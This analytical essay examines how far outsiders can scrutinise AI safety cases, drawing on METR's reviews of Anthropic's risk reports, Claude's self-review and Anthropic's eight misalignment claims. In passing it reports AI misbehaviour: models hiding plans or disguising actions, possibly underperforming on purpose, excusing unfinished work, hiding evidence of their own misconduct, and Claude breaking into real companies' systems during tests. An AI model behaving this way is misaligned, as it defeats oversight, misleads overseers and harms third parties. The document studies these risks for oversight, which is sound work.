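METR's access and Anthropic's control over what METR published changed from one review to the next. For their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight".

| METR's 2026 review | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic's check changed |
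|---|---|---|---|
| March, sabotage | Unredacted report, answers to questions | Redaction and veto | One point reworded |
| May, automated R&D | Private supplement, answers to questions | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| October, misalignment | Internal report only | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| November, speed-up | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redaction | Most of the key evidence removed |

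Anthropic redacted more from the review for which METR had seen the most information than from any other. A review without redactions is therefore weak evidence that a company is being open, since the reviewers may not have seen anything it needed to hide.

A veto is more worrying than a redaction, because readers might see only the favourable reviews. Anthropic reduced this problem in the March and May reviews by letting METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports. If a review had then not appeared, people could have asked why, though they wouldn't have known what was in it. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. For the November assessment, METR could also tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

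### Evidence that is hard to write down

Outsiders also lack some evidence that nobody is trying to hide, such as the impressions people form by working with a model every day. In the February survey, Anthropic's staff thought that Opus 4.6 had a lot of "raw power" but lacked taste and couldn't manage a vague task lasting a week. One of Anthropic's listed safeguards is informal monitoring, which in practice means that an employee may notice something odd during ordinary work. METR also reported an impression that Opus 4.6 often seemed to make excuses for unfinished work in its reasoning, for example by calling a solution "directionally correct", but gave no count.

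People outside the company can check an impression of a model by using it themselves, but only if the model is public. METR couldn't do this for unreleased models in its November assessment, so it had to rely on records and on what the staff told it.

Such impressions can be badly wrong, even when people report them honestly. The 16 people in the February survey estimated that the same model made them anywhere from 30% to 700% more productive. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, respondents said on average that the best internal model made them work about 12 times as fast. METR gave these polls little weight, and estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, since an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait weeks for a training run. But a reader who heard only about the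 polls could easily overestimate how much faster the models were improving.

### Claude's review of Anthropic

Anthropic also gave a copy of its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the August report's misalignment section misrepresented or omitted anything, or redacted too much. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Claude had much wider access than Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed the same section with only the internal report.

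Claude first noted its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It found the section candid and largely faithful to the records, but called part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some of the tests had leaked into the training data. Claude also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how well its models behave, when it could have published a less detailed account.

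Anthropic published these criticisms, called them fair, and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. Claude also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the official risk level, which outsiders would have had little chance of discovering.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing criticism of itself, but the criticism came from its own model, Claude, which answered the company's question with the access the company chose. A model that behaved badly might also hide the evidence. Readers can't check whether Claude missed anything important in those 24 minutes, and they don't know what the redacted incident was. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now require an outside audit of the risk reports, but The Next Web reported in August that the trust hadn't asked for one.

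### A gap that Anthropic had missed

Access to private evidence helps people find a flaw only if they look in the right place. In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible", partly because automatic filters block dangerous requests. But from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters were off for about 50,000 contractors who chatted with the models to produce training data, generating about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have flagged suspicious exchanges.

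No reader of the February report could have found this gap. METR hadn't reviewed the sections on weapons, and Anthropic later admitted that it had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. After discovering the gap, the company had a model search all the contractors' messages. Most of the transcripts it flagged came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

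Anthropic still raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed that it didn't know about.

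## Which parts of an AI safety case could broad public scrutiny test?

Readers can test some parts of a company's safety case without access to its private evidence. The table covers the main parts, assuming the developer publishes about as much as Google DeepMind and Anthropic have. It also applies to risk reports, which have the same parts.

| Part | What outsiders would need | What they could find | Who could settle a dispute |
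|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and scope | The text | A conclusion broader than its argument | Any careful reader |
| Definitions | The text | Missing or shifting meanings | Any reader can show the gap, but the developer must fill it |
| Logic | The text, with all premises stated | Steps that don't follow | Anyone, once the premises are clear |
| Arithmetic and statistics | The numbers and the method | Wrong calculations | Anyone who can redo them |
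| Cited literature | The sources | Sources that don't support the claim | Usually anyone who reads them |
| Evaluation code | The code, tasks and scoring rules | Bugs and near-duplicate tests | Anyone who can run the code |
| Results on released models | The same model version and settings | Scores that don't repeat, or missed abilities | Anyone, if the model succeeds; nobody, if it fails |
| Completeness of the hazard list | The list and knowledge of the field | A missing hazard | Experts can judge whether it matters, but nobody can prove the list complete |
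| Fit between tests and real use | Details of the tasks and of real use | Obvious mismatches | Experts in part, and later experience |
| Staff surveys | The questions, answers and follow-up | Leading questions, miscounted answers | An access reviewer with the records |
| Internal safeguards | Non-public access | Gaps in the description | An access reviewer |
| Probability judgments | The reasons and past forecasts | Inconsistent or overconfident estimates | Often nobody in advance |
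| Standard of acceptable risk | A plain account of the risk and who bears it | A standard they reject | A legislature or regulator |

### What readers can check on the page

The public can often spot a badly worded claim, and the developer can fix it easily. One reader complained online that Anthropic's risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model was too optimistic about keeping risks low. The reader understood that many Anthropic employees saw no achievable way to keep them low if the company built far more powerful AI within a few years. The reply was that Anthropic had meant only specific problems, and the sentence in the report now covers "at least the alignment failure modes we have identified in Mythos Preview". The reader didn't need access to the model to make this complaint, though it helped to know something about what employees thought.

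How a claim's terms are defined can determine whether anyone can test it. In its August report, Anthropic defined misalignment as a property of a computation inside the model, not of its behaviour. The report counts a computation as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to act. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, liked most of this definition but thought breaking a rule for a good reason shouldn't count as misalignment.

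Anthropic acknowledged that the tools for seeing such computations may not exist yet. A reader can therefore tell from the definition alone that no behavioural test, inside or outside the company, will directly settle whether a model is misaligned.

Readers can also redo calculations and look up sources, as they did with the strontium figure in WASH-1400 and the essays behind Google DeepMind's "expert consensus". These checks take time, but readers don't need anyone's permission to do them.

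### Rerunning the tests

Google DeepMind published the code for its stealth and situational awareness tests, a decision that Barrett and colleagues praised. Anyone can look for scoring mistakes in code like this, such as marking a correct answer wrong because of an extra space. Running the code will show whether a suspected mistake is real.

Testing a released model is harder, because it may behave differently from the version the developer tested. For example, developers normally run cybersecurity tests with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, as Anthropic did in the tests where Claude broke into real companies' systems. The public versions come with those safeguards. If a public model refuses a task, an outsider may not be able to tell whether the model is capable of it.

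The most capable model may also not be public. Anthropic's August report covers Model 2, which its staff "heavily used", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

It is hard to tell from published scores how far Model 2 is ahead of Mythos 5, the next most capable model in the report. Model 2 led by 1.5 points on a general index of abilities, a gap Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. An outsider who tested an earlier model and allowed for a month of progress might badly underestimate what Model 2 can do for Anthropic's researchers.

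### What the results mean

Outsiders who know a field can find hazards that a developer left out. Google DeepMind's safety policy treats misuse, automated research and misalignment as separate risks. Barrett and colleagues noticed that the policy leaves out combinations of these risks, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming.

Outsiders find it harder to judge whether a test resembles real use, and a good test can also stop being informative. Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted by Axios. Readers can see this when scores get close to the maximum, but those scores don't show what the model would do on a harder task. Readers can also compare test scores with what people manage to do with the model, but only after its release.

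Developers could make staff surveys much easier to check by publishing the full questionnaire, which would have let the public see the word "modest" in Anthropic's. Publishing each person's answers would let readers recount them, but in a group of 16, colleagues might recognise each other's answers. Staff who expect this may answer more cautiously or more loyally. METR (2026) recommended a bigger sample, which would also help with anonymity.

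Readers can agree about all the evidence and still reach different probabilities because they started from different ones. Suppose a standard requires the chance that a model is scheming to be below 0.25%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% before seeing any tests would need results about four times as likely from a model that isn't scheming as from one that is. Someone who started at 20% would need results about 100 times as likely. Readers can't look up the right starting probability or find it by rerunning the tests.

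### Anthropic's eight claims

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report is a good test case because the company set out its argument as eight numbered claims. The section focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2.

Anthropic divides misalignment into several kinds. It is known if the company has reason to think it exists, and otherwise unknown. Pervasive misalignment appears across a wide range of situations, so training or testing should reveal it, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in situations narrow enough for them to miss. Engineered misalignment is the kind that somebody causes on purpose. For each kind of misalignment that arises naturally, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

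risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented

Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, meaning it is true by definition. But readers can't do the multiplication, because Anthropic gives most of the factors in words. It calls unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and says its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm. One reader might take this to mean a 1% chance of misalignment with 30% of the harm not prevented, and another a 5% chance with 50% not prevented. The first reader would then put the risk at 0.3% of the full harm and the second at 2.5%, about eight times as much.

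The claims are listed here roughly from the most to the least open to public testing:

| Claim | Best public test | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Threat modelling is sufficient | Look for a missing pathway to harm | Could refute the claim but never confirm it |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Try released models in unusual situations | Could reveal new cases, but not how much harm to expect |
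| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Collect incidents that outsiders have seen | Could add to the known cases |
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Run similar tests on released models | Could cast doubt on the claim, but not test Model 2 |
| 8. Risk from engineered misalignment is low | Examine the reasoning | Could expose gaps in it |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Repeat some experiments on open models | A little, since much of the evidence is about Anthropic's own training |
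| 5. Harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Examine the reasoning | Very little without access |
| 6. Harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Examine the reasoning | Very little without access |

Claim 7 depends on a list of eight pathways, from models deliberately doing poor safety research to models undermining decisions in major governments. Mowshowitz objected that the list covers models that intend harm but neglects models that cause it as a side effect of pursuing something else. Anyone can confirm that Anthropic's definition excludes honest mistakes, but whether it should exclude them is a matter of judgment.

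He also thought the list couldn't serve the purpose Anthropic gave it. The company chose these eight dangers and worked out how to deal with each one, so being well prepared for them is weak evidence that it is prepared for a danger nobody listed, just as a student's score on practised questions is weak evidence of how they will do on new ones.

A large number of users could be especially useful for testing Claim 4. Mowshowitz found Anthropic's argument for this claim weak because it relied mostly on the company's experience so far. If a model misbehaves only in rare situations, a small team of testers may never think of them, but millions of users will put a released model in situations that nobody planned. But users can't find situations that arise only inside Anthropic, and they may never encounter the ones that matter most, such as a model becoming confident that nobody is testing it.

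For Claim 2, outsiders can report incidents they witnessed, but some incidents appear only in the company's records. To find cases where Claude had broken into real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts that this search had missed, and they contained another incident, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That result is reassuring, but no member of the public could have run the search. Even people who agree on the list of incidents could disagree about how much harm to expect from a model that behaves this way.

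Several of the other claims depend on Claim 1, as Anthropic acknowledges. The company hasn't seen certain kinds of bad behaviour and takes this as evidence that they are absent, which makes sense only if its models would struggle to hide them. In its tests, the models were poor at keeping their plans out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. An outsider who got a released model to do these things well would weaken Claim 1, at least for that model. Further failures by the model would support the claim less strongly, since it might be underperforming on purpose.

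Claim 3 relies partly on experiments in which Anthropic trained models to misbehave and partly on details of how it trained Mythos 5 and Model 2. Mowshowitz said he found both hard to evaluate from outside. Researchers could repeat the experiments on models that anyone can download, but the results might not apply to Claude.

On Claim 8, Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic was right but worried that part of its argument was wrong, and he preferred not to give details in public. This can limit any public review, because the people who find the most serious flaws may have good reasons to keep quiet. He did discuss another part of the argument, the claim that people who might tamper with a model are unlikely to want a catastrophe. He pointed out that somebody could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and accidentally cause something much worse.

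Claims 5 and 6 are about monitoring and other safeguards. Readers can judge whether the reasoning makes sense, but only people with access can test whether the safeguards work.

Readers can also check whether the eight claims are consistent with each other. The total risk includes the risk from engineered misalignment, so it can't be lower than that risk alone. In Claim 8 Anthropic called this risk "low", yet it also wrote that its arguments probably still supported an overall rating of "very low". Mowshowitz noticed the mismatch. It didn't change the overall rating, which Anthropic had already set at "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic could also reply that it had used "low" more loosely in Claim 8, and without strict definitions nobody could disprove this.

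### Making judgments easier to check

A developer can't prove a judgment, but it can publish dated predictions that might turn out to be wrong. For example, it could predict a 5% chance that anyone will get a certain released model to complete a certain task by 1 June. A single prediction like this is weak evidence about the developer's judgment, because even if the true chance were 15%, there would still be an 85% chance that nobody succeeded.

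A longer record is more informative, but the evidence builds slowly. Suppose the developer gives each of 20 independent events a 5% chance. Even if those estimates are exactly right, three or more of the events will happen about 8% of the time, so three wouldn't be enough to show that the developer was overconfident. Predictions also can't test an estimate that a catastrophe happens once in a million years, so they would have to be about warning signs instead. The developer chooses which predictions to make, and it can sometimes influence the result, for instance by restricting who can use the model.

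Publishing tests so that outsiders can rerun them can spoil the tests, because later models may learn the tasks from the internet. Memorised answers will make a model look safer than it is on a test of good behaviour. On a test of a dangerous ability, they will make it look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. Some tests can't be made public at all, because a good test of weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge.

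The developer could publish half the tasks, along with a cryptographic hash of the other half. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. When the developer released the remaining tasks, readers could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered them. Until then, they would have to trust the scores.

The same tension appears in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies. The proposal calls for audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible where possible, but also aims to stop companies from gaming the criteria.

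A developer could also state in advance what would make it withdraw a claim. Barrett and colleagues thought Google DeepMind's case especially needed this, because it relied on the models lacking certain abilities that the company was working to give them, such as an understanding of their own situation, which makes an assistant more useful. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true, since a change to a model or its software can make a finding misleading within days or weeks.

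Such a condition constrains the developer only if the developer can't easily rewrite it. The August report included new wording for two of Anthropic's risk thresholds. Mowshowitz considered one change fine and worried that the other was too narrow, but he also said that he no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects the company to change a threshold or find a way around it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Readers can at least compare the old and new wording. A strict condition might also force a company to stop using a model over a technicality, and a company that fears this will write vaguer conditions.

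Rewards for counterexamples would give people a reason to look for them, as Microsoft's $50,000 did for SIKE. They work best for claims that something cannot happen. A single success refutes "the model cannot do this task", but not "the model is unlikely to do this". Anthropic worded nearly all of its eight claims in terms of likelihood or low risk, so a sponsor would have to offer the prize for something narrower, such as getting a released model to pass a particular test of whether it can hide its reasoning. Somebody would still have to judge the entries, which curl's developers have found takes a lot of work. Winners might also have to report dangerous methods in private, in which case other people couldn't confirm that they deserved the prize.

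When evidence has to stay secret, developers or reviewers can still tell readers how much the conclusions depend on it. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information "was important to our conclusions". Barrett and colleagues also propose that developers explain what part the hidden evidence plays in the argument.

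A more useful note would give the conclusion with and without the hidden evidence. If a reviewer wrote "we rate the risk low, but from the public evidence alone we would have said moderate", readers would know how much the rating depended on evidence they could not see. But a more exact note would also reveal more about what the developer removed, and readers could not check the note itself.

### Who should check the rest?

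Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information can't be enough, because many of the important details are confidential for good reasons and need experts to interpret them, and because the public is right to be sceptical of companies that assess themselves. They want independent auditors to have deep, secure access to companies' private information, much as financial auditors do.

They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice in AI, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

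Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations, including METR, that already review AI companies, so they may be inclined to favour more of this work. But Anthropic (2026), which would be among the companies audited, also wrote in a policy framework that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI. METR's reviewers needed the company's records to find the missing survey answer, which supports the same conclusion.

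Audits would still require the public to trust somebody. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and that a separate body oversee the auditors. Under those rules, even people who don't understand language models could check who paid an auditor, what the auditor had access to and whether the company could block publication.

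Barrett and colleagues also want trusted reviewers to see restricted evidence, but they think open review is valuable even when parts of a case stay confidential. They expect it to bring in more critics and help the field develop better review standards. Their own review is good evidence of its value, because they found the CrowdStrike counterexample without any private information. But they worry that publishing criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases. A company that publishes nothing avoids this criticism, so companies may stop publishing voluntarily if those that share the most are also criticized the most.

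A more pessimistic view is that the hardest part is writing an argument that outsiders can audit. A developer might have enough evidence to persuade an expert who studied all of it at length, but be unable to turn that evidence into a thorough argument without important errors. In that case, a rule requiring a fully auditable argument could hold back a safe model. On this view, researchers should put less effort into tests that can only reassure people and more into tests that could produce clear evidence of danger. The public is also better placed to help with tests for danger, since one clear demonstration can persuade people who would never read a long safety case.

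Mowshowitz became slightly less confident that the risk was low after reading the August report, because he thought its arguments were weak and assumed they were the best Anthropic could find. That inference is less secure if the best evidence was secret or hard to write down. But a company with no good evidence could offer the same excuse, and readers couldn't tell the difference. Auditors with access might be able to tell, which seems to be the strongest reason for having them.

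### How much risk is acceptable?

Technical knowledge helps people estimate how likely a model is to cause a disaster, but it doesn't determine how much risk they should accept. The people who would be harmed are entitled to a say in that, whether or not they understand the model, just as people who live near an airport can object to night flights without knowing how a jet engine works. Google DeepMind accepted part of this when it called the question of which harms are severe "the purview of society".

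Anthropic's August report contains several choices of this kind. The company considered both the total risk from its models and the extra risk they add given that other companies are building similar ones. If every company judged itself only by the extra risk, each might look acceptable even though the total risk was not. Anthropic also discussed the benefits of being a leading AI company. Engineers have no special authority on whether those benefits can justify a risk to people who never agreed to it. People without engineering expertise can also ask why the report's main categories leave out cyberattacks, a choice Mowshowitz found odd.

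The public would need a plainer account of the risk than it now gets. Anthropic called the misalignment risk "low", but Mowshowitz read the same 186 pages and was inclined to say "medium". Neither word lets people compare the risk with others they already accept, such as living near a chemical plant. A rough range of probabilities would be more useful, as would a statement of who could be harmed and what those people would gain if the developer went ahead.

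People would still disagree about how much risk to accept. Someone with an illness that AI might help to cure may accept more than someone who expects to gain nothing, and neither is making a mistake that an expert could correct. A legislature or regulator would have to set the limit. Anyone who invites comments on an AI safety case should also expect people to ask whether the model should exist at all, as they did about nuclear power in Britain. Those questions would need to go to somebody with the authority to decide.
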